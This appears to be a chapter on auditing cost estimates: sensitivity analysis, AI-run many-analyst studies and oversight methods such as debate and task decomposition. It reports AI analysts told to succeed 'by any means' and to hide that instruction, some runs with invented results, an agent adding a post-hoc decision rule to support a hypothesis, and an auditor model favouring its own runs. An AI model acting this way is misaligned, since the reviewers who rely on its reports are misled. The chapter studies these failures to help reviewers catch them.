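The statistician Andrea Saltelli has campaigned for years against testing one input at a time, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, his paper with Paola Annoni, uses geometry to show why. The ranges of three inputs can be drawn as the sides of a cube, with the analyst's best estimates at the centre. Moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All the tested points therefore lie on or inside a ball that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 0.25% of the space, and the analyst has tested nothing outside it. Saltelli (2016) likens this to "total blindness" about what the model does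 when its inputs move freely.

That criticism is too strong for the office-tool estimate. The estimate rises whenever any input rises, so the worst case occurs when every input is at its lowest, and one extra calculation finds it. The criticism is stronger for a workbook with thousands of formulas, where nobody knows in advance which combination of inputs is worst. For instance, a higher price may help until it triggers a penalty clause that applies only at high volumes.

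One-at-a-time tests are also adequate when a model just adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number, but such models seem uncommon. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields for *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019). They found that 42% had not explored their inputs properly, and fewer than one in ten used a model that was clearly of this simple type. They suggest that one-at-a-time testing persists because some modellers don't know the alternatives, and because the result is easy to interpret when only one thing has changed. Others may prefer not to find out how wide the range of answers is, since a client who has paid for a cost-benefit analysis doesn't want to hear that the project could produce a large gain or a large loss.

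### Shares of the variance

Varying every input at once produces a spread of results but doesn't show which inputs contribute most to it. Variance-based analysis divides that spread among the inputs. Its two standard measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', and *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) provides the formulas and free software for calculating them.

Let *y* be the result and *x*ᵢ one of the inputs. The first-order index is

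*S*ᵢ = V[E(*y* | *x*ᵢ)] ÷ V(*y*),

where V is the variance and E the average. To calculate it, fix *x*ᵢ at one value, let all the other inputs vary, and note the average result. Do the same for every other value of *x*ᵢ. If those averages differ a lot, *x*ᵢ matters. The index is their variance as a share of the total, which is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of *x*ᵢ. Whether finding out is worth the cost is a separate calculation.

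The total index also counts the effects that *x*ᵢ has in combination with other inputs:

*T*ᵢ = E[V(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ)] ÷ V(*y*),

where *x*₋ᵢ stands for every input except *x*ᵢ. This time, the analyst fixes all the others, measures how much the result varies with *x*ᵢ alone, and averages that variance over all the settings of the others. If *T*ᵢ is zero, the input makes no difference anywhere in the ranges and the analyst can leave it at a fixed value.

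An assumption's first-order and total indices can be far apart. Suppose a firm has bet $1 million on an exchange rate, and a reviewer knows neither which way the rate will move nor which way the firm bet. If both are 50-50, learning one still leaves the firm equally likely to win or lose, so each has a first-order index of 0. But each has a total index of 1, because once the other is known, it determines the result. A reviewer who looked only at first-order indices would dismiss both as unimportant.

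The gap is small for the office-tool estimate. The table below lists the indices when every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent. Its last column shows a shortcut that needs no simulation.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Share by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the tool | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Minutes saved per task | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| Tasks per user per week | 18% | 20% | 18% |
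| Saved time that is useful | 53% | 55% | 57% |

The shortcut works for any estimate that multiplies independent factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances of independent quantities add up. If each range spans the same number of standard deviations on the logarithmic scale, then

share of factor *i* = [ln(highᵢ ÷ lowᵢ)]² ÷ the sum of the same quantity for all factors.

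The top of the range for useful time is 2.5 times the bottom. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, which squares to 0.840. The same calculation gives 0.261 each for minutes and tasks, and 0.113 for the share of staff. The four add up to 1.475, and useful time makes up 57% of that. So useful time, the assumption the report leaves out, accounts for more of the uncertainty than the three stated assumptions combined.

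A few assumptions usually dominate because each factor's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its range's width on a log scale. A range three times as wide as another on that scale contributes nine times as much variance. In a product of ten factors, the reviewer can often ignore the seven or eight with narrow ranges.

An assumption can account for a large share of the variance without being able to change the decision. At a price of $5 million a year, the shares would be the same, but no combination of values in these ranges would change the decision. Variance shares are most useful when the reviewer already knows that the decision is at risk and wants to know which assumptions to examine. Puy and colleagues add that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are very lopsided or fall into separate clusters. One example is a project that usually makes a little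 money but occasionally bankrupts its owner. The standard formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, which the volunteers' figures may not be.

### Factors the model doesn't contain

Sensitivity analysis can vary only what is in the model. If the AI analyst had run the variance calculation on its own three inputs, it would have attributed 41% of the uncertainty to minutes, 41% to tasks and 18% to the share of staff who use the tool. Those figures would be correct for that model, but a reviewer who relied on them would check a stopwatch trial when the largest source of doubt was missing from the model. The output would not show this, because the percentages add up to 100 whatever the model omits.

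The remedy is to turn the missing factor into an input. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* proposes this for health economics, where analysts usually test structural assumptions only informally, by presenting a few alternative scenarios. The analyst instead adds parameters for the structural choices to the model, and can then vary them like any other number. For example, a parameter set to either 0 or 1 can determine which of two formulas the model uses. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) similarly recommend varying a model's mathematical relationships and boundaries at the same time as its variables, in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*.

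In the office-tool estimate, let *c* be the minutes spent checking each task and *p* the share of the remaining time that people put to use. The annual value becomes

$55.2 million × *p* × (12 − *c*) ÷ 12.

The original report assumes that *c* is 0 and *p* is 100%. Two minutes of checking reduces the value to $46.0 million, and a *p* of 65% reduces it to $35.9 million. The tool still pays for itself after either change alone, but not after both, which together reduce its value to $29.9 million. A reviewer who tested checking time and idle time separately would have concluded that neither affects whether the tool pays for itself.

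Someone still has to think of *c* and *p*, so the questions about omitted steps and rival definitions come first. The arithmetic then shows which answers matter to the result.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Variance shares depend heavily on the ranges, which an AI analyst may supply along with the estimates. Suppose the AI had included useful time but given it a range of 80–100%. By the shortcut, useful time's share of the uncertainty would drop from 57% to 7%, the lowest of the four factors. It also could no longer reverse the decision on its own, since 80% of $55.2 million is $44.2 million. Most readers would then overlook the assumption, even though it was listed with its range and share.

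There is some evidence that AI-written ranges tend to be too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models for rough numerical estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and for a range for each answer at a stated level of confidence. Ranges that should have contained the right answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% confidence and 64% when asked for 99%.

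The commercial models in that test were small, cheap ones that are now out of date, and the test used puzzles about pennies rather than business cases. Newer models may do better. As a rough guide, if errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range that contains the truth only 63% of the time is too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. Widened by that factor, the range for minutes saved would run from 6.5 to 17.5 instead of from 9 to 15, so its low end would equal the break-even value.

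Epstein and colleagues similarly widened the ranges. They measured how far the right answers fell outside the models' ranges on one set of questions, then used that to widen the ranges on a new set. The widened ranges contained the right answer close to the intended 90%, 95% and 99% of the time. The method needs a set of similar questions with known answers. An organisation that has kept its old AI-written estimates and recorded what happened could try it, but a reviewer with a single report about next year can't.

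A reviewer in that position can at least ask which kinds of uncertainty a range covers. A narrow range from the stopwatch trial, for example, doesn't account for how volunteers may differ from other staff. Official statistics can have the same limitation. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) object in *Sensitivity auditing* that the organisers of PISA, the international school tests, report only the standard error of each country's score. In past rounds some countries left out more than 5% of eligible pupils, such as recent immigrants or those with special educational needs, and the standard error doesn't reflect the effect of excluding them.

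### Auditing the framing and the ranges

Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to the decisions made before any calculation. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven rules for auditing models that inform public policy. An auditor should ask whether the model answers the right question, distrust mathematics that serves mainly to impress, hunt for assumptions, and check whether anyone has played down or exaggerated the uncertainty. The modellers should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, make their work open to inspection, and analyse all the uncertainties together.

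The rule about uncertainty applies to ranges. A modeller has a motive to narrow the ranges if honest ones would make the answer useless. Saltelli and colleagues cite the opposite case, in which industries exaggerated the uncertainty about a hazard to delay regulation. Training on human approval could also lead an AI analyst to favour precise answers, so the auditor has reason to check its ranges too.

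One of their cases, from a book by Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, shows how varying an input over a range can fail to reveal a wrong structural assumption. The safety analysis for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada used a model made up of 286 smaller models. The modellers let one important input, the speed at which water seeps down through the rock, vary between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Then investigators found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store. Rainwater must have carried it there within a few decades, which implied a speed of around 3 metres a year, or 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was running through cracks, so the result would have looked safe however carefully they varied the speed within their range.

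A second case concerns a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. De Jong and colleagues listed 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the original report had not stated. A workshop that included experts from the institute behind the estimate then ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result and gave each one a NUSAP pedigree score. The assumptions with the most influence had the weakest support. The most troublesome came from relative-risk figures that the institute had taken from other researchers. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. It was explicit in the ministry's question, which asked what the risk would be if they did, but a reader who saw only the final figure could easily have taken the causal link for a finding.

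A reviewer who is short of time can combine influence with pedigree and start with assumptions that move the result a lot but have little evidence behind them. In the office-tool report, the assumption about useful time accounts for 57% of the variance and has no supporting evidence, so it comes first. The assumption about minutes saved can wait because it has less influence and is supported by a trial.

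Asking whether the model answers the right question can change the decision in ways that no range would reveal, because the best choice may be missing from the report. The office-tool report compares buying the tool for all 10,000 staff with not buying it. If the supplier charges per person, the price is $3,000 a year each, and $12 million of the $30 million pays for people who never open the tool. Buying it only for the 6,000 who will use it would cost $18 million and lower the break-even share of useful time from 54% to 33%.

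The European Commission recommends the checklist in its guidelines on impact assessment. The evidence for it consists of cases like these, which its developers selected, and they concede that an audit can miss a wrong framing just as a sensitivity analysis can. An audit is also meant to involve many people, including those whom a policy affects, so one manager could not complete a full audit in an afternoon. The manager could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by talking to three people who already use the tool.

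### AI-built variants and estimates that run

Changing a number in a model takes seconds, but changing its structure can take days of reprogramming, so analysts rarely try more than a few alternatives. AI systems are making this faster. In November 2026, Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues presented an automated system for testing such alternatives in *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*. For each of two published models of the cost-effectiveness of treatments, a health economist described alternative structures, assumptions and settings, and supplied outside data, such as survival figures, for judging whether a result was plausible. The AI system then rewrote the models, checked each result against those data and summarised which choices mattered most.

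The system built and assessed more than 100 versions across the two models. Two health economists reviewed the work by hand and found both the versions and the plausibility judgements "highly accurate", but the published summary gives no error rates. The system relied on a person to name the alternatives. If that person overlooked a factor, all the results would omit it, and their agreement might make the conclusion look more reliable than it is.

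Mistakes in building the variants can also make a result look sensitive to an assumption when it isn't. *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* (2026) compares how closely Claude and GPT-5.5 reproduced published health models. In a cancer model, GPT-5.5's estimate of the extra quality-adjusted life years from a treatment was 82.5% of the published figure with one model structure and 103.7% with another, while Claude's ranged from 97.7% to 105.8% across three structures. In a different model, one result was 81.7% of the published value because the AI had misread how long the therapy lasted. A reviewer who saw only the variants could mistake such gaps for real effects of the structure. It helps if the AI system first rebuilds the original model and matches its published result, and if the reviewer then inspects by hand any variant that changes the decision.

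It isn't clear how much expert time such systems save. *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling* (2026), a review of the peer-reviewed work, found only proof-of-concept studies, none of which reported how many hours experts had spent writing the prompts and designing the process.

Reviewers can also ask for an estimate in a form they can run. Squiggle is a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers, and its developer, QURI, has released Squiggle AI, which turns a plain question into a Squiggle program. A language model drafts the program, repairs it until it runs, and then looks for suspicious results and adds documentation if the user wants. At launch, when the system used the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a typical program had 100–200 lines and cost 10 to 35 cents to produce, usually in under three minutes. The team member who used it most said it had cut the time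 to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes.

Writing an estimate as a program helps a reviewer mainly because the assumptions are lines of code with ranges attached. Anyone can change a line and see how the total changes, or add a line that the AI left out. With a written report, the reviewer has to rebuild the calculation first. But a program that runs isn't necessarily a good estimate. QURI warns users not to trust the default ranges or the key assumptions, because the ranges are often far too narrow and the models often leave out important considerations. It also advises generating several versions of each model, since different runs often give very different results.

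One of QURI's examples closely resembles the office-tool estimate. Squiggle AI was asked whether a ten-person charity should pay for the messaging service Slack. Its estimate assumed that a searchable chat history would save each user one to four hours a month, and put the return at about ten times the cost. A reviewer could add a line for the share of those hours that people put to use. If the tenfold return means benefits divided by costs, the subscription would break even if people used only about 10% of the hours, so the charity could safely skip checking that share and instead ask where the one-to-four-hour figure came from.

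## What does repeating an analysis with many AI analysts reveal?

A sensitivity analysis can vary only the assumptions that someone has put into the model. A reviewer can look for others by giving the same question and data to many analysts who work separately, then seeing where their answers differ. If one of twenty analysts allows for checking time in the office-tool estimate, a reviewer who compares the reports can notice that the other nineteen left it out, even if the reviewer hadn't thought of it.

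### Disagreement among human analysts

In a many-analyst study, many analysts use the same data to answer the same question. In a 2018 example, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to odds almost three times as high.

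A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse it. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. But according to the Max Planck Institute's *Same Data, Different Results*, most of the 504 reanalyses still supported the original study's main claim. Changing the analyst seems to change the size of an effect more often than the overall conclusion.

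In a multiverse analysis, one team lists the defensible options for each analytic choice and runs every combination. Five choices with three options each make 243 analyses. This leaves out any options the team didn't think of. Independent analysts may try some of those, but coordinating dozens of human teams takes months, so many-team studies are rare.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

AI analysts make these studies much cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used them to test three hypotheses, each on its own dataset. One was the red-card question, another was whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the third was whether Americans who watch more national TV news hold policy views that better match their stated ideology. The researchers specified which quantity to estimate, so the analysts could not disagree merely because they measured different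 things. Each analyst cleaned the data, chose a method, wrote the code and decided whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

The experiment used four 2025 models, now out of date, and five versions of the prompt, which the researchers call personas. One persona was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. The fourth had to search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth and most extreme had the same task, but was also told to succeed by any means and not to mention the instruction in its report.

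An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong target quantity or serious faults in method. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed (67%). The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the analyst was told to seek confirmation, and less than a quarter of the others.

The valid runs still disagreed, and on the TV-news question some estimated a positive effect and others a negative one. Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the TV-news question and 66 on the programming question. Few clients would write such an extreme prompt, so these gaps show how far someone could push a result rather than how much ordinary differences in wording matter.

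The gaps came from choices that would look ordinary in a methods section. On the TV-news question, sceptical analysts mostly used the survey's weights, which adjust for how it selected people, while confirmation-seeking analysts tended not to. On the programming question, the confirmation-seeking analysts removed outliers much more often. On the red-card question, the sceptical analysts more often accounted for the same player appearing many times in the data, which makes the estimate less certain.

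### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve helps a reviewer find choices like these. The chart sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options used to produce each one underneath. If the marks for one option gather at one end, the estimate may depend heavily on that choice, but the choice probably matters little if they are spread evenly.

The table below does the same for a small multiverse of the office-tool estimate. It combines two options for each of three choices and uses the formula that includes checking time and the share of the remaining time that people put to use.

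| Annual value | Staff who use the tool | Minutes checking each task | Remaining time put to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.9 million | 50% | 2 | 65% |
| $29.9 million | 60% | 2 | 65% |
| $29.9 million | 50% | 0 | 65% |
| $35.9 million | 60% | 0 | 65% |
| $38.3 million | 50% | 2 | 100% |
| $46.0 million | 60% | 2 | 100% |
| $46.0 million | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| $55.2 million | 60% | 0 | 100% |

In the last column, the four lowest estimates use 65% and the four highest use 100%. The options in the other two columns are mixed. All three estimates below the tool's $30 million cost use 65%, so the reviewer should look into that choice first. At 65%, either lower adoption or two minutes of checking is enough to reverse the decision.

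Real specification curves are rarely this tidy. When 73 human teams examined whether immigration reduces support for social policy, the choices that researchers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates.

### Choices that a fixed list misses

A curve can show only recorded choices. Bertran and colleagues sorted their analysts' choices into a fixed list of categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that, for one set of 207 red-card analyses, a third of the 1,120 recorded items did not fit the list.

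ForkSCOPE instead builds its list from the analysts' code. A language model picks out each decision in a script, gives matching decisions the same label, and groups the alternatives. It classifies two decisions as alternatives if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script. For example, dropping players with no skin-tone rating and filling in the missing ratings are alternatives, but dropping those players and adjusting for a player's position are separate choices because an analyst could do both.

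Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 human ones, and it found 317 separate choices. They call 17 of these pivotal, because at least a quarter of the analyses faced them and the analysts were divided. They measured division by the effective number of options,

1 ÷ the sum of the squared shares,

which had to exceed 1.5. An even split between two options scores 2, while a 90–10 split scores only 1.22.

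Sixty percent of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the earlier list. ForkSCOPE also found that some analysts had tried different specifications in code they didn't deliver, so a reader of the final script would not know that the result was one of several.

Roughly 7–9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the report, so they were hidden assumptions in the strict sense. That rate is uncertain because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the files, and the researchers don't know which reading is more accurate.

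The choice most strongly linked to the verdict was how an analyst calculated standard errors, which determine whether an effect counts as significant. The choices were not assigned at random, so some of that link may come from other choices that tended to accompany it. A model using 36 of the choices predicted about 29% of the variation in verdicts for analyses it had not seen, but only 8% of the variation in effect size. Building the list of choices cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis.

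### Rebuilding a report from its text

Repeated runs can also show what an existing report leaves out. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the remaining differences came from choices the written method did not specify.

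Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, try to reproduce 72 results from a published study of immigration and attitudes to social policy. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance of a result right about 69% of the time and Codex about 78%, but they almost never matched the exact figures. When they also had the original code, they matched all the figures.

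Much of the gap came from four decisions that neither the paper nor its supplement mentioned. One was how to handle the value 999,996 in the income data, which was a code for people who had not answered. An analyst who missed this would treat it as their actual income. Different choices on these four decisions changed the number of people in an analysis by up to about 1,000. The exercise also revealed an error in the published table, where one result had two significance stars instead of one.

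A reviewer could use this technique on any report that describes its method in words, but it would not expose the main problem in the office-tool report. That report gives the whole formula, so every analyst who followed it would get $55.2 million. To find an assumption that is part of the stated method, the reviewer has to give the analysts the original question and data without the report.

### When every run makes the same choice

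Many AI analysts may all make the same assumption. In the #fincap project, 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses using 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected 158 runs. On five of the six hypotheses, the middle 80% of estimates covered a narrower range for the AI than for the human teams. For the yearly change in clients' share of trading volume, that range was 0.1 percentage points wide for the AI and 3.7 for the human teams.

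For this hypothesis, every AI run fitted a straight-line trend, which only 35% of the human teams did, and no AI run removed or capped outliers, which about a third of the human teams did. A specification curve of the AI runs would include only one option for each of these choices, so it could not show whether they affected the result. Someone who saw only the AI runs might still think the answer was almost certain.

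The typical AI answer also tended to differ from the typical human answer on the more complex hypotheses. For example, the median estimate of the yearly change in market efficiency was −0.2% among AI runs and −1.1% among human teams.

Many human teams made the mistake of calculating the trend by averaging percentage changes, which can badly distort an annual figure when the changes are daily. The AI runs avoided this. No AI run treated outliers, possibly because GPT-5.2 never saw the trades. The data were confidential, so it wrote its code from a description of them.

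Alizadeh and colleagues found much more variety when they had Claude Code and Codex design their own tests of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Twenty runs of Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, compared with 342 from 20 human teams, and none of the agents' model specifications was identical to a human one. Part of the contrast with #fincap arises because Huang and colleagues recorded the choices behind each run's answer to a hypothesis, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification a run tried, including its robustness checks. Even so, both agents tended to leave out Eastern European countries, which only 5–10% of their runs included, compared with 25% of the human teams.

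More runs help only if some of them would make the choice differently. If a share *q* of runs would do so, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

When *q* is 10%, twenty runs give an 88% chance. In Zhang and Coston's healthcare setting, the newer models corrected for past decisions in 2% of responses when the prompt didn't mention the problem. At that rate, twenty runs would include a correction a third of the time, and about a hundred runs would include one 87% of the time. If no run would ever allow for checking time, more runs won't help.

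### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

After producing its estimates, an AI analyst still has to choose what to conclude from them. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this step by telling the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 2 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt, and in 18 with the new instruction.

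The estimates themselves had barely changed. The share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance. Codex's supporting verdicts rose from 3 to 5, which could also be chance, so the problem may not be common to all agents. Simply telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis had little effect on either agent's verdicts.

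Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule might state in advance that the hypothesis counts as supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant. The number of Claude Code's plans with such a rule fell from 11 to 8. That drop is too small to explain 16 extra supporting verdicts, and at least six of the eight runs with a rule still supported the hypothesis. The conclusions changed more. Claude Code quoted a rule from its plan when giving its verdict in ten of the neutral runs, but in only two of the confirmation-seeking runs.

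One of those runs introduced a new rule at the end and judged the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed the predicted way. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 18 estimates came from overlapping data and could share the same bias. A reviewer should therefore check whether the report's verdict follows the rule in the plan, and be suspicious of a rule that first appears in the conclusion.

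The agents were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that they set out to deceive anyone. The instructions came from the person who requested the analysis, and someone who reads only the finished report would not know about them.

### Choosing which run to report

A client can get a convenient answer without using a biased prompt. If 10% of neutral runs support a claim, a client who orders twenty runs has an 88% chance of getting at least one supportive report. That report may contain no errors and pass every check on its code, so the reader's only protection is to know about the other nineteen runs.

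Bertran and colleagues therefore propose reporting the whole distribution of results, together with the prompts and models that produced it, instead of a single analysis. This makes selective reporting harder, but the reader still has to trust that the distribution is complete. An organisation commissioning the work could fix the prompts, the number of runs and the decision rule beforehand, and ask for the records of every run.

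The distribution also depends on which analyses count as valid. Leaving in poor analyses exaggerates how much competent analysts would disagree, while an auditor that is too strict may remove sound but unusual ones. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models being tested, and it rejected fewer of its own runs than of any other model's. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have shared their assumptions. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the runs by hand and found no major disagreements with the auditor.

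The share of runs that reach a conclusion is also not the probability that the conclusion is true. Suppose 17 of 20 AI analysts recommend buying the office tool, and three reject it because they deduct the time people spend checking its output. A majority vote would favour the purchase, but those three may be the only analysts that considered how people use the tool.

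## Can splitting an analysis into small parts make it checkable?

If 17 AI analysts recommend the office tool and three reject it, the only question they disagree on is how long people spend checking what the tool produces. A manager who could go straight to that question would not need to read all twenty reports. Several proposals for supervising AI are meant to make this possible through decomposition, which means splitting a question or an analysis into smaller parts that people can answer or check separately. The proposals belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work they could not check unaided.

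### Dividing the work

In factored cognition, a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits the idea to the research organisation Ought. Ought also argued for supervising an AI system's process, or judging the steps of its work instead of only the result. Process supervision suits long-range estimates because nobody can reward an AI system for an accurate ten-year forecast until the ten years are over.

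Iterated amplification uses the same kind of division to train a model. In the version described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person receives a question, thinks of a useful sub-question and passes it to a copy of the model. After several sub-questions, the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question, and the model learns to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are random and the person does all the work. Once the model has learned to answer some simple questions, the person can use its replies to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If a question is about a hundred-page document, the person never has to read it in full, because each sub-question can concern a small piece of it.

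The finished model answers in one go, and its method will generally differ from the tree of sub-questions used in training. So a reviewer who wants to check a report in parts needs a tree made for that report. Christiano and colleagues tested their method only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program divided each problem into sub-questions. They acknowledge that this provides no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks.

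*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which splits up the judging of work rather than the work itself. People train a simple model by rating what it does. That model then helps them rate a more capable one, which in turn helps them rate the next. Someone judging an AI-written novel might have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. For a cost estimate, the assistants could check the arithmetic and the sources.

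Leike and colleagues warn that the list of things to judge must be complete, because the new model may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates. For example, if nobody rates whether an estimate includes every cost, training does not reward the model for including them all. They suggest that one model could propose the list and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into larger ones at later stages.

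### The office-tool estimate as a tree

The top question in the tree is whether the tool is worth more than $30 million a year. To answer it, a reviewer needs to know how many hours the tool saves and what an hour is worth. The number of hours depends on four further questions, so the whole estimate rests on five questions at the bottom of the tree.

| Question | Report's answer | What a person can check |
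|---|---|---|
| How many people will use the tool? | 6,000 | Log-in records from a trial |
| How many tasks a week will each do with it? | 20 | The trial's usage log |
| How many minutes does it save per task? | 12 | The trial's timings and instructions |
| How many weeks a year do people work? | 46 | The leave policy |
| What is an hour of their time worth? | $50 | Payroll |

The reviewer can split any of these again. The 12 minutes, for example, might be the difference between 30 minutes without the tool and 18 minutes with it. The reviewer would then need to know when timing stopped, and could find out from a single line in the trial's instructions. If it stopped when the draft appeared, the 18 minutes don't include any time spent checking the draft.

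A person also has to check each step that combines the answers to smaller questions into the answer to a larger one. None of the five questions covers the assumption that people put every saved hour to use, because the analyst makes it only when multiplying the hours by $50. It helps to ask at each of these steps whether the combined answer could be wrong even if all the parts were right.

The tree makes checking easier only if someone asks the right questions. If a reviewer asked only how many minutes the tool saves and saw 12 in the trial's results, they would approve the estimate.

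### Ruling on one disputed step

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to look for what the tree leaves out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places, because the debate has narrowed to a fact about passports. A debate can also bring up an unstated assumption, as it does here, since the judge had not thought of the passport before Alice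 mentioned it.

The office-tool debate could be just as short. Alice claims that the tool saves 12 minutes per task, and Bob replies that the figure leaves out time spent checking. Alice answers that the trial counted that time, so the judge only has to read when the trial stopped timing each task.

Debate can also find a wrong number in a long calculation. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same method works for a cost model with 1,024 lines. Alice states the total and the subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks one that is. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a subtotal for each part. After ten rounds of this, only one line is left for the judge to check.

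In theory, debate could let a judge who can make only quick checks settle questions whose full argument is far too long to read. This assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. The approach also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers have to test in each setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. When it saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

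Early experiments on whether debate helps human judges had conflicting results, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer questions about short stories. A 2023 experiment with the same set of questions found that it did. The later team thought its result differed because its judges could question the debaters, chose when to end the debate, and could not read the story at all. A manager who can't see an AI analyst's run record is in a similar position to those judges. But the stories contained the evidence needed to settle each question, whereas the records behind an estimate may not.

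### Ten small errors in the same direction

Suppose a reviewer accepts any part of an estimate that is within 10% of its true value. If the estimate multiplies ten factors and each is 10% too high, every factor passes, but the result is about 2.6 times the true value (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

Errors in random directions do much less damage. If each of the ten factors were equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the result would be within about 22% of the truth two times in three, and all ten would be too high only once in 1,024 estimates. As with the office tool's inputs, the danger is greatest when the errors share a cause, such as a supplier who provided all the figures. To keep the result within 10% of the truth then, the reviewer would have to keep each factor within about 1% of its true value. Prompts that split a forecasting question into a chain of probabilities have the same weakness.

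Reviewers can check few real inputs that precisely, but they can note whether each suspected error would push the total up or down. If all ten factors seem slightly generous, reviewers have good reason to distrust the total, even if no single factor is wrong enough to reject.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debate can also fail when both sides know that the conclusion is false. A dishonest debater presents a long argument in which at least one step is wrong, but neither side can tell which. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called it obfuscated arguments.

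*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how an argument split into small parts can still be hard to check. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but he can only guess where. If one claim in ten is false at each level, three rounds of guessing lead him to the flaw once in 1,000 debates.

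Something similar can happen with a cost estimate. Suppose an estimate for a new hospital has 500 lines that each look reasonable, but the total is half of what similar hospitals cost. The reviewer has good reason to think the estimate is wrong, but would have to accept it under a rule that it stands until someone identifies the faulty line.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The debate proceeds as follows:

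1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks the claim is.
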